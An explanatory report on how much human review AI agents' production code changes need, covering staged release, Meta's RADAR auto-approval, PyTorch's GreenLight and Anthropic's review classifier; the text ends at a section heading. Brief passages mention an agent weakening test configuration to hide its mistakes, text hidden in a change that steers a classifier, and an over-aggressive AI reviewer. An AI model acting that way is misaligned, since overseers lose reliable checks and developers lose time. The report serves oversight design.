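# How much human review autonomous agents' production changes need before they take effect

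## How a change reaches production and what human review is for

A production change is any alteration to the software, configuration, data or infrastructure that real users or operations depend on. For most of the software industry's history, people wrote these changes, and in most professional teams a colleague reviewed each one before it took effect. AI agents now write many of them. An agent here is a language model that repeatedly edits files, runs commands and reads the results until the tests pass or it runs out of attempts. Some agents can only propose changes, while others have credentials to alter a running system directly. An organisation that uses either kind has to decide which changes a person must review before they take effect, how closely, and who is responsible for the rest.

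In human review, a person who did not write the change examines it and decides whether it may proceed. The formal practice dates from 1976, when Fagan, at IBM, described code inspections, in which a group read a program line by line in long meetings. Today, a reviewer reads the change in a software tool, usually alone, leaves comments, and approves it or asks for more work.

### The path of one small change

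Suppose an online shop's invoices are sometimes off by a cent, and a developer asks an agent to fix the rounding. The agent edits a branch, a separate copy of the code that customers don't use. GitHub, the code-hosting company, confines its Copilot cloud agent to a single branch and lets only people with write access to the project start it. If the edit is bad, someone can delete the branch, losing only a little computing time.

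Once it has a candidate fix, the agent opens a pull request, a set of proposed code changes submitted for review before they are merged into the shared code, and automated tests run against it. By default, GitHub does not start the tests until someone with write access has looked at the code and approved the run, because the system that runs them may have access to passwords and tokens. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to waive that step, though GitHub acknowledged in *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) that the faster feedback comes with risks. A leaked token is the only harm at this stage that deleting the branch will not undo.

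The review comes next and ends in an approval, the recorded decision that the change may proceed. A gate is a software rule that blocks a change until it meets stated conditions. It can count approvals but cannot detect whether the approver read the change. A common gate requires one approval from someone other than the author. When an agent writes a fix, it is unclear whether the developer who asked for it can give that approval, because the developer didn't write the fix but isn't independent of it either. Under the rules in GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, that developer's approval does not count toward the required number.

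In a sample of public GitHub projects, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that 40.1% of agent-written pull requests had no examiner except the developer who invoked the agent, while 21.5% of human-written ones had no independent examiner. Agents' work therefore comes out as better reviewed than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but worse reviewed if the developer counts as the author.

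The approver can also be an AI reviewer, a model that examines a change and comments on it, blocks it or approves it. In 2026, GitHub began allowing Copilot code review's approval to count toward the required number of approvals (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to chosen parts of the code. Copilot cloud agent, which writes the changes, still cannot approve or merge its own pull requests.

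Merging a change means accepting it into the shared code. Before the merge, rejecting the rounding fix wastes only the work that went into it. Afterwards, someone has to submit a second change to reverse it, which is fairly easy unless other work already builds on the fix. Deployment, the step that puts merged code into service, may follow minutes or weeks later.

Clare Liguori, an engineer at Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, gives an unusually complete account of what happens next (AWS, 2021). At AWS, merging a change starts an automated pipeline, and code review is the last step that requires an engineer's approval. The reviewer therefore has to judge both whether the code is correct and whether the team can safely release and withdraw it. One team's checklist includes whether existing monitoring will cover the change and whether the team can roll it back without problems.

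The pipeline builds the code, runs it in several test environments, and then begins a staged release, which gives a change to a few users first and widens only if nothing goes wrong. The first stage is a single machine or container that serves at most ten per cent of a region's requests. The release then moves to a quiet region, a busy one, and finally groups of regions at a time. Between stages the pipeline waits while software monitors for errors, slow responses and overloaded processors. The wait is at least one hour after each single-machine stage, twelve hours after the first region, and two to four hours after each later group. A typical change takes four or five business days to reach every region.

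If an alarm goes off during a release, the pipeline rolls back to the previous version, often starting before the on-call engineer responds to the page. Engineers don't have to watch releases, and usually they don't. AWS still schedules releases for working hours so that someone can step in quickly if the rollback isn't enough. It also asks for more scrutiny, from its most senior engineers, when an urgent fix needs to move through the waiting periods faster.

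Staged release shrinks the blast radius, which is the number of users, systems or records that a faulty change can damage before something stops it. Rollback restores the old code but doesn't undo what the new code has already done, such as sending customers wrong invoices. The new version may also have stored data in a form the old version cannot read, a problem AWS tests for beforehand.

### Changes that skip the path

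Some changes reach production by a different route. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had two outages in late 2025 that show the difference. On 18 November its network failed for about two hours and ten minutes, and on 5 December it stopped serving 28% of the applications behind it for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that the company released new software in stages, first to employees and then to growing shares of customers, and automatically reversed a release if anything looked wrong. Configuration changes skipped these stages and reached the whole network within seconds, and a faulty one set off each outage.

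The November change was an automatic update to a system that detects bots, so there was no pull request for anyone to review. Both faulty settings also reached code that assumed its input would always be valid. A staged release of that code would probably not have exposed the weakness, since the bad input arrived only later. By spring 2026 Cloudflare was releasing most configuration changes through the same gradual process as software, and was using AI reviewers to flag departures from its engineering rules. Each flagged departure requires an extra review by a person.

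An agent with a command line and the right credentials can restart a server, change a permission or delete a table of customer records, and the effect is immediate, as it was with Cloudflare's old configuration system. There is no merge step at which to require approval, and no rollout to a small group of users first. Human review can be required only before the command runs, and how much can be undone afterwards depends on backups and on what the command did. In the same 2021 submission, AWS advised government agencies to keep people away from direct access to systems and data as far as possible, and to give them tools that permit only a minimum set of operations. That advice was about human operators, but it applies to agents with little change.

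### The jobs of review

The classic study of why teams review at all is Bacchelli and Bird's *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013). They watched and interviewed 17 developers at Microsoft, sorted 570 review comments by hand, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Finding defects was the top motive for 44% of the programmers, and improving code that already worked, for instance by making it more readable, was the top motive for 39%. Far fewer put knowledge transfer first (8%), or team awareness (9%), or shared ownership of the code (6%). (The shares overlap, so some respondents evidently gave more than one first reason.)

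In practice, only 14% of the 570 comments concerned defects, and most of those pointed out small slips in logic. Five comments were about security. Comments on improving the code made up 29%, and the next largest group was questions from reviewers trying to understand the change, along with the replies they got. Bacchelli and Bird concluded that understanding is the main difficulty in review. Programmers rated finding defects as the task that requires the most understanding, and 91% said that unfamiliar files take longer to review. Counting comments understates the value of finding defects, since catching one serious defect can matter more than fifty remarks about naming. It also leaves out what reviewers learned without commenting.

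Finding defects is the part of review that a machine can most plausibly take over. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) goes further and argues that agents can do all the jobs of review at lower cost. The case is good for defects, and it improves with each generation of models. An agent can read the full file, the test suite and the history of every function, run the tests, and apply the same scrutiny at any hour, whereas people were never especially reliable at this. But a model may miss in review the same mistake that a related model made when writing the code. To address this, Monperrus proposes requiring several independent agents, potentially built on different models, to agree before a change proceeds.

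Sharing knowledge is harder to automate. Monperrus proposes that agents write explanations and updated documentation with every merge. But an explanation helps a team only if someone reads it, and reviewers came to know the system by reading the changes. Agarwal and colleagues developed a theory of review from 3,100 blog posts, articles and forum threads. One of its propositions is that automated review weakens both knowledge transfer and the team's sense of owning its code. They call the resulting gap comprehension debt, meaning that the code works but nobody can explain why it is written the way it is. Their sources record what practitioners believe, so this is a hypothesis with a clear mechanism, but the effect has not been measured yet. Monperrus partly agrees, conceding that informal conversation would decrease and that teams would need pair programming and mentoring to replace it.

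Ownership means that a particular person will explain the change, repair it, and take the blame if it fails. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* rules forbid AI agents from adding the sign-off line that certifies a contribution, because only humans can legally certify it, and make the human submitter responsible for reviewing all AI-generated code. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries and found little outright rejection of AI-written pull requests. Respondents similarly wanted an identifiable person to look after the change once merged, along with a limited scope, a reason for the change, and evidence that it works. When these are missing, the reviewer has to supply them, extra work that Rahman and colleagues call reviewability debt. These answers are self-reported, and reviewers with a long queue may be less careful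 than they say.

The remaining job of human review is to leave evidence for auditors. Many organisations must show separation of duties, meaning that nobody can both make and approve a change alone. For that they need an audit trail, records that show an outsider who changed what, when, and on whose decision. GitHub signs Copilot cloud agent's changes, names the developer who requested them as co-author, and links each one to a log of the agent's session. In such a record, approval from someone who never read the change can look just like careful approval. Conversely, an AI reviewer may catch every defect in the rounding fix and still leave the auditor unable to tell which person decided to accept it.

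### Degrees of human involvement

Microsoft's *Reviewer Guidance* tells reviewers to "Read every line changed", which is as involved as a reviewer can be without rewriting the code. It gives a person the best chance of noticing errors such as an agent rounding each item when it should have rounded the total. Bhati (2026) points out in *Beyond Code Generation* that it also limits an organisation's output to what its people can read. Under a heavy load, reviewers tend to start skimming.

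A reviewer can instead judge only the intent of a change, meaning whether it should exist and whether its approach suits the system. Google's code owners worked this way long before agents. The engineering book on Google's Abseil site describes one reviewer who checks correctness and a code owner who decides whether the change belongs in that part of the codebase, without reading every line. But the first reviewer was still a colleague who had read the lines. If a model does that part, Agarwal and colleagues' theory predicts that comprehension debt will grow even when the person judging intent is attentive.

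In review after release, a person examines the change once it is live. This can preserve much of the learning and ownership, and it may catch slow-acting faults, but it cannot prevent the first harm, so it suits changes that are easy to reverse. With a veto during a delay, the change takes effect at a set time unless someone objects. AWS's waiting periods would allow for this, but Liguori reports that nobody actively watches most deployments. A veto does little good unless someone knows the change is pending and understands it well enough to stop it.

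When no human is involved, a change passes only through automated gates before it reaches users. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Quality*, accepts this for low-stakes work such as prototypes and throwaway code, but argues that elsewhere, if people do not read the code, rigorous automated checks must take their place. In Agarwal and colleagues' sample, about 14% of merged human-written pull requests also had no human review. The share for agents' pull requests fell from over half in mid-2025 to near that level by early 2026.

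Researchers have graded human control of machines for decades, a practice that *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work. For AI agents, Feng and colleagues (2025) propose five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. At the fourth, the user is an "approver", whom the agent consults only when it fails or reaches a risky step. At the fifth, the user is an "observer" with activity logs and an emergency off switch. Feng and colleagues ask how to keep approvers from disengaging and giving meaningless approvals. Their levels describe how an agent works, which is separate from how its output gets accepted. An agent can run unsupervised for hours on its own branch, and its output can still get a line-by-line review at the end.

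### When review is worth its cost

Review is worthwhile when the loss it is likely to prevent outweighs the reviewer's time and the delay. Engineers can estimate each of these, but the rule settles some cases without numbers. The loss prevented depends on how likely the change is to do harm, how likely the reviewer is to notice, and how much damage would occur before something else stopped it. Good staged release therefore makes review less valuable for faults that monitoring can detect, such as crashes and slow responses. Review is most valuable for faults that monitoring misses, because staged release does not limit their damage. An invoice that is wrong by a cent, for example, would not set off the kind of alarm AWS describes.

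Monperrus cites estimates that developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review, and that useful feedback routinely takes more than a day to arrive. Waiting can also be dangerous. Cloudflare hurried its December change to defend against a software vulnerability that attackers wanted to exploit, and a day's wait for review would have left customers exposed. Agents also increase the number of changes that need attention. Bhati reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, estimate that coding tools up to and including autonomous agents raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180% but the number of releases by only 30%. Review is one of several stages that could explain the gap.

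A policy that sends every change to a person ignores these differences. Agarwal and colleagues propose that such a policy lengthens delays, and that reserving human approval for consequential changes shortens them. Bhati likewise recommends fitting the checks to the risk, so that a documentation fix gets far less checking than a change that could do serious damage. By the same reasoning, an agent's command to delete customer records is worth having a person review even if the agent is nearly always right, because the review takes a few minutes and no later stage would limit the loss.

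## Meta: low-risk changes merge without a human reviewer

Meta lets software called RADAR approve the code changes that look least likely to do harm. The name is short for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review, and "diff" is Meta's word for a pull request. By May 2026, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, some with human review afterward and others with none.

Meta built this system because its engineers were falling behind on code review. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. Over a year, the number of significant lines of code per human-merged change rose by 105.9%, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. Meta attributes more than 80% of the growth in the number of changes to AI agents. If both figures cover the same changes, each developer now submits about three times as many lines as a year earlier, while colleagues have no more time to review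 them.

Meta had already tried to speed up human review by nudging reviewers and recommending suitable people for each change. Such gains are unlikely to keep up with a threefold increase. RADAR instead looks for changes that a person may not need to read. There are many candidates, since more than 14% of Meta's changes only improve existing code, for example by deleting unused parts or reorganising a file without altering what it does.

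### From submission to merge

RADAR first identifies who or what wrote a change, because the later rules depend on the source. The change must then pass a series of checks. If it fails at any point, it goes to a person, so the only consequence of an overly strict check is an ordinary review.

The early checks are simple rules. RADAR handles only the latest version of a change, and it skips drafts, requests for comments, and changes that someone has already rejected. The automated tests have to be in an acceptable state. A change is also ineligible if it contains a phrase or touches a file path on Meta's forbidden lists.

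RADAR excludes open-source code and code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX), however safe the change looks. SOX is the US law that requires public companies to keep controls over their financial reporting. The likely reason for the SOX exclusion is separation of duties, since auditors want a second person involved even when the estimated technical risk is low. RADAR would probably exclude the online shop's one-cent rounding fix if someone submitted it at Meta, because invoices feed into the accounts.

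The next check uses the Diff Risk Score, a machine-learned estimate of how likely a change is to cause harm in production. Researchers had shown by 2000 that a module's history of changes helps predict its faults. Meta uses the score in about 20 tools, including one that recommends reviewers for risky changes and another that manages code freezes, periods when most changes have to wait. Risk models have mostly been used to warn people, who then decided what to do, but RADAR uses the score to help determine whether a person reviews the change at all.

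Meta sets the cut-off as a percentile. A threshold of P50 admits the safest half of changes, P20 the safest fifth, and P5 the safest twentieth. These percentiles rank changes by relative risk and don't give the probability that a change will fail. If agents made every change at Meta twice as risky, a P50 threshold recalculated from recent changes would still admit half of them. A company that uses percentiles therefore also has to track its actual failure rate.

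The score also seems to cover code changes better than configuration changes. Meta hopes to build agents that work on both once it has "a greater understanding of configuration risks", which suggests that it doesn't yet trust its predictions for configuration. This gap matters because configuration changes set off both of Cloudflare's outages. Meta also wants to explain scores to engineers in plain language, so they can reduce the risk or give feedback when the model is wrong.

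After a change is scored, an AI reviewer reads the changed code. It looks for signs of safety, such as added logging, updated tests or the removal of dead code, and for signs of risk. In particular, it checks that the change doesn't alter business logic that needs human judgement. A change to what the program does can still pass if the reviewer finds it correct and low-risk enough, but a single sign of risk sends it to a person.

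Meta's tool decides whether to approve a change, whereas most AI review tools write comments for people to consider. It approves a change only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 across everything in the change. That threshold is strict, but a score of 8 shouldn't be read as an 80% chance of being right, because a model's confidence ratings mean little until someone has compared them with how often the model is correct.

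RADAR also applies deterministic validation, which uses fixed rules rather than model output. An approved change from an automated source then waits for a period that Meta can adjust, during which a person can still reject it. To do so, someone has to know that the change is pending, which is a lot to expect when RADAR reviews as many as 25,000 changes a day.

### Four routes through the system

How much of this process a change goes through depends on where it came from, and the table shows the main differences. The thresholds for AI-written changes apply to one organisation within Meta and its partners, and other organisations can set their own.

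| | Fixed code transformation | AI-written transformation | RACER runbook | Human-authored change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What Meta vets beforehand | The transformation itself | The configuration | The runbook and its 60-day record | The author's role, on-call rotation and, for interns, time employed |
| Risk threshold | None | P20 | P50 for trusted runbooks, P20 for others | P5 by default |
| AI reviewer reads each change | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
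| Daily cap | No | No | Yes | No |
| Remaining human role | Approving the transformation | Possible veto before the merge | Possible veto before the merge | Author decides whether to merge; a colleague may review later |

A fixed code transformation, or codemod, is a program that makes the same kind of edit in many places, such as renaming a function. The same input always gives the same output, so once people have approved the program, reviewing each edit adds little. These changes therefore skip both the risk score and the AI reviewer. The danger is that a mistake in the program would be repeated everywhere.

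When a language model writes the edits, approving the instructions is a much weaker check on the results, because the model can follow the same instructions well in one file and badly in the next. Meta therefore vets the configuration and also has the AI reviewer read every change.

RACER is a Meta system that generates changes from runbooks, which are predefined instructions for a recurring task such as clearing out dead code. RADAR accepts a runbook only if its record over the previous 60 days shows safe merges, few reverts and little controversy. Runbooks on an approved list then get the P50 threshold, and the rest get P20. Meta also caps the number of changes each runbook can produce a day, from 10 to 2,000 depending on the runbook.

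The 60-day record is a sensible requirement because it measures how well a runbook has done on the code it changes, which no general benchmark can. But the record won't include a fault that takes three months to surface, and if Meta replaces the model behind a runbook, much of the record will cover the old model's work. In both cases, the caps limit how many bad changes a runbook can produce before someone notices, though reversing even one day's output at the upper limit would be a big job.

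One organisation within Meta has relaxed the threshold for bots so much that the score has almost no effect, leaving the decision to the AI reviewer. This appears to be the organisation that uses P50 and P20, so the exemption may cover only some of its bots. RADAR's layers are adjustable, so "passed RADAR" can mean different things in different parts of the company.

For a human-authored change, the author must be a software engineer, data engineer or data scientist, or have made more than ten changes in the past year, and must belong to an on-call rotation, the rota of people who respond when something breaks. Interns must have worked at Meta for at least 60 days. If none of the usual exclusions applies and the change passes the AI reviewer and the risk threshold, RADAR marks it as verified, and the author can merge it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. RADAR then applies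 stricter criteria, and changes that meet them skip the later review too. The author can always choose to wait for a human review before merging.

To merge without a human reviewer, an engineer's change must by default be among the safest 5%, while a trusted bot's need only be in the safest half. The looser threshold for bots makes sense because a trusted bot has a record of doing one narrow job repeatedly, whereas an engineer's next change could be anything. The stricter threshold for engineers just leaves more of their changes in the normal queue, where colleagues already expect to read them.

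The human route matters for agents too, because an agent may have written the code in a "human-authored" change. Meta acknowledges that engineers use AI in changes under their own names and that this blurs its categories. A developer who has an agent write a fix counts as its author, and once RADAR waives the later review, nobody else needs to look at it. The author's job and on-call duty give some assurance that a responsible person will answer for the change, but not that this person has read it.

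### Selection bias in the safety figures

Meta reports that changes RADAR reviewed have one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents. Both differences were statistically significant in Meta's tests. The main problem with the comparison is selection bias. RADAR picks changes because they look safe, so they should cause fewer problems than other changes no matter who reviews them. The comparison therefore mixes this existing difference in risk with any effect of the review itself.

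Selecting low-risk changes can by itself produce a ratio like Meta's, without any automation, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that people review every change at a company, and that the company ranks the changes by risk and divides them into quarters. The safest quarter has 2 reverts per thousand changes, and the others have 3, 5 and 10, an average of 6. The safest quarter's rate is one third of the average for the rest, the same ratio as Meta's.

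The example also bears on Meta's claim that it loosened the rules without losing safety. Meta moved a risk threshold from P25 to P50, after which RADAR's approval rate reached 60.31% of eligible changes. Meta doesn't give the earlier approval rate, so the size of the increase is unknown. Its evidence on safety is that the ratios of one third and one fiftieth hold across all 535,290 changes, but that total combines changes from before and after the move.

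Separate ratios for each period wouldn't be enough either. If the imaginary company automates the safest half of its changes, the automated group averages 2.5 reverts per thousand and the remaining group 7.5, so the ratio is still one third. Both averages have risen because a batch of medium-risk changes moved from the riskier group to the safer one, although no individual change has become more or less likely to fail.

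Changes between P25 and P50 presumably went to human reviewers under the old threshold and could skip them under the new one. Comparing their revert rates before and after the switch would give some evidence of what the reviewers had contributed, but Meta doesn't report those rates. The comparison would still be imperfect because, as Meta acknowledges, onboarding, the models or the validation rules may have changed at the same time as the threshold.

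The denominators may also make both rates too low. Meta divides by all the changes that RADAR reviewed, but RADAR merged only 62% of them (331,720). The other 203,570 include changes that it passed to people, some of which may never have merged and so could not have been reverted. In the worst case, if every revert and incident came from changes that RADAR merged, the rates for those changes would be about 1.6 times as high. The ratios would then be a little over a half for reverts and about one thirty-first for incidents. The incident figure would still be impressive, so this problem matters much less than selection.

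Reverts and incidents are also imperfect measures of harm. Engineers sometimes revert a change as a precaution, and sometimes repair a fault without declaring an incident. When several changes merge close together, it can be hard to tell which one caused a fault. Meta itself lists these problems. These measures may also miss more faults in unreviewed changes, because someone has to notice a fault before reverting it, and fewer people are in a position to notice one when no colleague has read the change.

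A randomized trial would address most of this. Meta could randomly select a small share of the changes RADAR approves and send them to human reviewers anyway. It would learn how often reviewers ask for a correction that matters and, in time, whether reviewed changes are reverted less often. Incidents are rare, so a trial might need to run for a long time to measure any effect on them. But Meta handles more changes than almost anyone and could run such a trial with modest effort.

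### What review could still have prevented

Meta may still be right to skip the reviews. To decide whether people should read these changes, a company needs to know how much harm the changes do without a human reviewer, because that is the most a reviewer could have prevented. It doesn't need to know whether RADAR is as good as a human reviewer.

Suppose that other changes at Meta cause one incident per thousand, an invented figure. At one fiftieth of that rate, the 331,720 changes that RADAR merged would have caused about seven incidents. Human review of all of them could have prevented seven incidents at most, so people would have had to read at least roughly 50,000 changes for each incident prevented. Selection bias supports this argument, because the risk score is meant to find changes where review has little left to prevent. However, the limit of seven depends on the true incident rate,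 which Meta gives only as a ratio, and a count of incidents ignores how bad each one was.

Meta adds in a footnote that experts examined all the incidents by hand and "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". Taken literally, this tells us little, because a reviewer who had detected the fault would normally have stopped the change before it caused an incident. Meta probably means that no human reviewer *would have* detected the faults, which would be a much more informative claim, but the footnote doesn't quite say that.

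If that is the meaning, the experts were still judging after the event. Hindsight usually makes a fault look more obvious than it was, which should have inclined them to think a reviewer would have caught it, so their answer deserves some weight. But they presumably worked for the company whose system they were judging. The number of incidents matters too. If there were ten, a finding of zero out of ten would be statistically compatible with reviewers catching about a quarter of such faults. It would also help to know how the same experts would have judged incidents from changes that people did review. If they had said that nobody could have caught those either, the footnote would be evidence of the limits of code review in general and would show little about RADAR.

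The claim is at least plausible. In Bacchelli and Bird's study at Microsoft, most of the defects that reviewers commented on were small logic errors. Such an error in a low-risk change may never cause an incident, and the faults that do may depend on how the change interacts with systems that a reviewer can't see in the diff.

Some reviews also prevent very little because nobody does them properly. In *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, the web-hosting company Vercel looked at its own record and classed 18% as rubber-stamped in under five minutes. It now uses an AI classifier to identify low-risk changes that can merge without human review. Vercel argues that most changes in a mature codebase don't need agreement on what to build, only confirmation that the result works, which AI handles well. If reviewers were already approving these changes without checking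 them, dropping the requirement loses little. But five minutes may be ample for a two-line fix, so speed alone is weak evidence that a reviewer wasn't paying attention.

The case for skipping review also depends on what happens after the merge. Meta warns that its results come from a company with standardised tools and extensive automation of testing and release. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, relies on releasing changes quickly. It reports in *AI is approving our pull requests* that agents drive more than 93% of the pull requests in its two main codebases, and that more than 19% are approved automatically, with no human reviewer. A merged change takes 12 minutes on average to reach production. Intercom argues that small, frequent releases are safer because engineers can find and reverse a problem while they still remember the change. Fast rollback works well for crashes,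 but less well for subtle errors such as an invoice that is wrong by a cent, which could go unnoticed for weeks.

### Time saved and knowledge lost

Meta reports that RADAR cut the median time changes spend waiting for and undergoing review by 35%. It also claims a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time from publishing a change to closing it, but a time cannot fall by more than 100%. Meta may mean that human-reviewed changes take 330% longer (4.3 times as long), which would make the reduction about 77%. If it means 3.3 times as long, the reduction is about 70%.

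On either reading, the total time fell much more steeply than the review time, possibly because automated changes don't have to wait for a busy author to come back and merge them. The comparison also has the same selection problem as the safety figures. Low-risk changes tend to be simple, so people would probably have got through them faster than average too. Meta describes its method as similar to difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups change over time to cancel out fixed differences between them, but it doesn't publish the full model. The 35% is best read as a rough estimate of what RADAR saves on the changes it handles. Reviewers may also have more time for difficult changes, because fewer trivial ones reach their queue.

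Neither reverts nor hours measure what colleagues no longer learn when they stop reviewing changes. Meta concluded from a network analysis that the trade-off is favourable for now, because the changes RADAR handles are unlike those that people typically review. That makes sense for dead code, since a team loses little by not reading about the removal of an unused function. Meta cautions that the balance may shift as RADAR covers more changes, and the move to P50 widened its coverage. Each loosening probably adds changes from which a reviewer would have learned slightly more about the system than from the previous batch.

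### GreenLight and the maintainers of PyTorch

PyTorch, an open-source machine learning library, began at Meta, and many of its developers still work there. RADAR excludes open-source code, so it would not cover PyTorch's public repository. *PyTorch's playbook for AI coding, as of May 2026* (Yang, 2026), written by one of the library's developers, set out a plan for an open-source version of RADAR. That version now exists as GreenLight, and according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026), it lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from the project's own maintainers. InfoQ notes that other companies are automating approval in similar ways, including Anthropic, where a classifier decides how many people must approve a change.

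PyTorch's plan limits automatic approval to changes written by maintainers who already have the right to approve changes to the same files. Yang says the system relies on trust in the author and aims to remove friction from changes that are already easy to review, without lowering the standard for merging. The plan is narrower than Meta's RADAR, which can merge changes from an automated source with no person involved. Under PyTorch's plan, each change must come from a known person who could have approved it for a colleague.

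A maintainer who submits AI-generated code is also supposed to have read it. PyTorch's main repository doesn't accept AI-generated code that nobody has reviewed, and the playbook says people who use AI in place of typing should read every line and take responsibility for it. Automatic approval therefore replaces only the second reader. The arrangement depends on maintainers being honest about what they've read, which a project can reasonably ask of a small group of people it knows, but not of every stranger who submits a pull request.

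PyTorch's developers allow unreviewed AI code in separate experimental repositories if someone owns the code and reviews its overall design. The code must also pass an AI review and sit behind an interface designed by a person, so that the team could discard all of it and rewrite it. They would also consider allowing unreviewed code in the main repository if it came with a verifier, a program that checks the code's output, and people had reviewed the verifier. This is attractive for some problems because checking an answer can be much simpler than producing one, and people would still review the program relied on to catch errors.

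The playbook also proposes a cooldown for each area of the code so that its owner can see a change before it merges. During the cooldown, the change can't merge unless the owner endorses it. If the owner doesn't respond by a deadline, the change can proceed with normal review. RADAR's delay gives anyone a chance to object, while PyTorch's would give that chance to one named person who understands how the code fits together. A named person is more likely to use it, and would keep learning about the code by doing so.

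PyTorch's developers have had a problem that Meta's figures don't show, which is an AI reviewer that objects too much. In October 2026 the same developer reported, in a note listed in Yang (2026), in *AI Agents*, that Claude, Anthropic's model, was too aggressive as a code reviewer, and wrote guidance for it on when to request changes. The hard cases included faults that predated the change, faults that might never occur in practice, and real faults too minor to justify an elaborate repair. Yang thinks the right answer in each case depends on the circumstances, and recommends fixing old problems separately. In a system like RADAR, an AI reviewer that objects too readily does no direct harm, but it sends people easy changes that the system was meant to handle without them.

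## Anthropic: a classifier decides how many people must approve

Anthropic's classifier determines whether two people, one person or no one must approve each change to Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The company described this arrangement in October 2026. Seven months earlier, its AI reviewer could comment on a change but could not approve or block it.

### From commenting to clearing changes

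In March, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* introduced the reviewer to customers. The company was already running it on nearly all its own pull requests, because output per engineer had tripled in a year and reviewing had become a bottleneck. Several agents looked for bugs in parallel, checked the findings to filter out false alarms, and posted the rest in order of severity, but approval remained "a human call". An average review took about 20 minutes and cost $15 to $25.

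The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% before it had the reviewer to 54% afterwards. The increase suggests that many changes had been getting little scrutiny, though a comment doesn't always prevent a fault. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but this would understate the error rate if they ignored doubtful findings without marking them.

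The reviewer found something in 84% of changes over 1,000 lines and in 31% of those under 50 lines, which a hurried colleague approves at a glance. A one-line change would have broken authentication for a production service, and the engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it.

By July, the Claude Code team was relying increasingly on automated review for the "outer layers" of its product, though people still reviewed critical changes by hand, the programmer Simon Willison noted. Claude Tag, an agent that people instruct through the messaging service Slack, was merging 65% of the team's product engineering pull requests.

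In August, Anthropic as a whole reserved human review for regulated or truly critical code, according to its deputy head of information security, Clinton, in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. Some codebases kept strict human approval throughout. Elsewhere, the company logged the reasoning behind every automated approval, and people checked a sample weighted towards riskier changes. A new AI reviewer started in shadow mode, with people approving its comments until they had some trust in it. The security team also tried to slip malicious changes past it.

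The March and August accounts cover the whole company, while the July and October ones cover the Claude Code team, which may have been ahead of the rest, so together they don't show how a single rule changed over the year. Anthropic also recommended more caution to its customers than it practiced itself. In August, it still advised them in its course *AI in the PR review loop* to require a code owner's approval before a merge. That is sensible advice for a company without the other checks Anthropic has built around review.

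### The layers around a change

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), written with Osmani and another colleague, is the source of the October account. Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code, and the team has also moved most of the code reading to machines. The checks below apply to finished changes. Claude Code has separate rules for approving individual actions an agent takes while it works.

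Most review now happens before a pull request exists. Claude runs the tests, the build and a linter (a program that flags suspicious or untidy code) and has to show the output. A second agent then reads the diff. It hasn't seen the conversation in which the first agent wrote the change, so it can't simply adopt that agent's reasons for thinking the change is correct, although both agents are Claude.

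Once someone opens the pull request, the required tests run on several platforms, along with type, build and packaging checks. A failure blocks the merge. The AI reviewer also has agents look for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each finding, and only the findings that survive the vote are ranked by severity. A security review runs separately.

On the Claude Code team, an open finding from either review blocks the merge, so the AI reviewer can now hold up a change by itself. In June, by contrast, findings neither approved nor blocked customers' pull requests, according to Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation.

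A reviewer with that power can waste a lot of effort. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. PyTorch's developers had a similar complaint about Claude. According to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), a blog post by the pseudonymous developer paddo, the Claude Code team's reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

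The next layer is a classifier that reads the change and decides whether zero, one or two people must approve it. Unlike Meta's RADAR, which can only waive a human review or leave it in place, this classifier can also require a second approver.

According to paddo, changes to some file paths always need a person's approval, whatever the classifier decides, including billing, the auto-updater and the files that configure the automated tests. The later layers would help little here. Monitoring may not notice a small billing error. The auto-updater delivers repairs to installed copies of the software, so a release that breaks it also stops the repair from reaching them. And an agent that can edit the test configuration can weaken the tests that would have caught its next mistake.

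A fixed list of paths is also harder to bypass than a classifier. Text hidden in a change might cause a model to classify the change as harmless, but it can't alter which files the change modifies.

In Anthropic's system, an agent's approval never counts as a person's. Instead, the system lowers the number of required human approvals to zero for routine changes. GitHub lets administrators count Copilot's approval toward the required number, so a change can satisfy a rule written for people without any person having approved it. Both approaches can let a routine change merge without human approval, but under Anthropic's rule nobody can later mistake an agent's approval for a person's.

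Approved changes then enter a merge queue, which applies each one to the latest version of the shared code and reruns the checks. Two changes can each pass their tests and still fail together, for example if one renames a function while the other adds a call to the old name. These failures become more likely as merges become more frequent.

After the merge, a flag, which is a switch that turns a feature on for chosen users, limits the new code to Anthropic's employees at first. In July, Willison noted that the team released only the features that employees kept using. The trial therefore also tests whether a feature should exist, a question a colleague might once have raised during review. It is less likely to expose faults in tasks employees rarely do, which may include paying an invoice.

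The release then goes to people who have chosen the latest version, and later to those on the stable one. The author and the on-call engineer watch for trouble. If something goes wrong, they can turn off the flag, fix the problem with another change, or revert the original change. The flag is especially useful for software that runs on customers' own machines, because a company can't withdraw an installed copy as quickly as it can restore an old version of a website.

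### "You land it, you own it"

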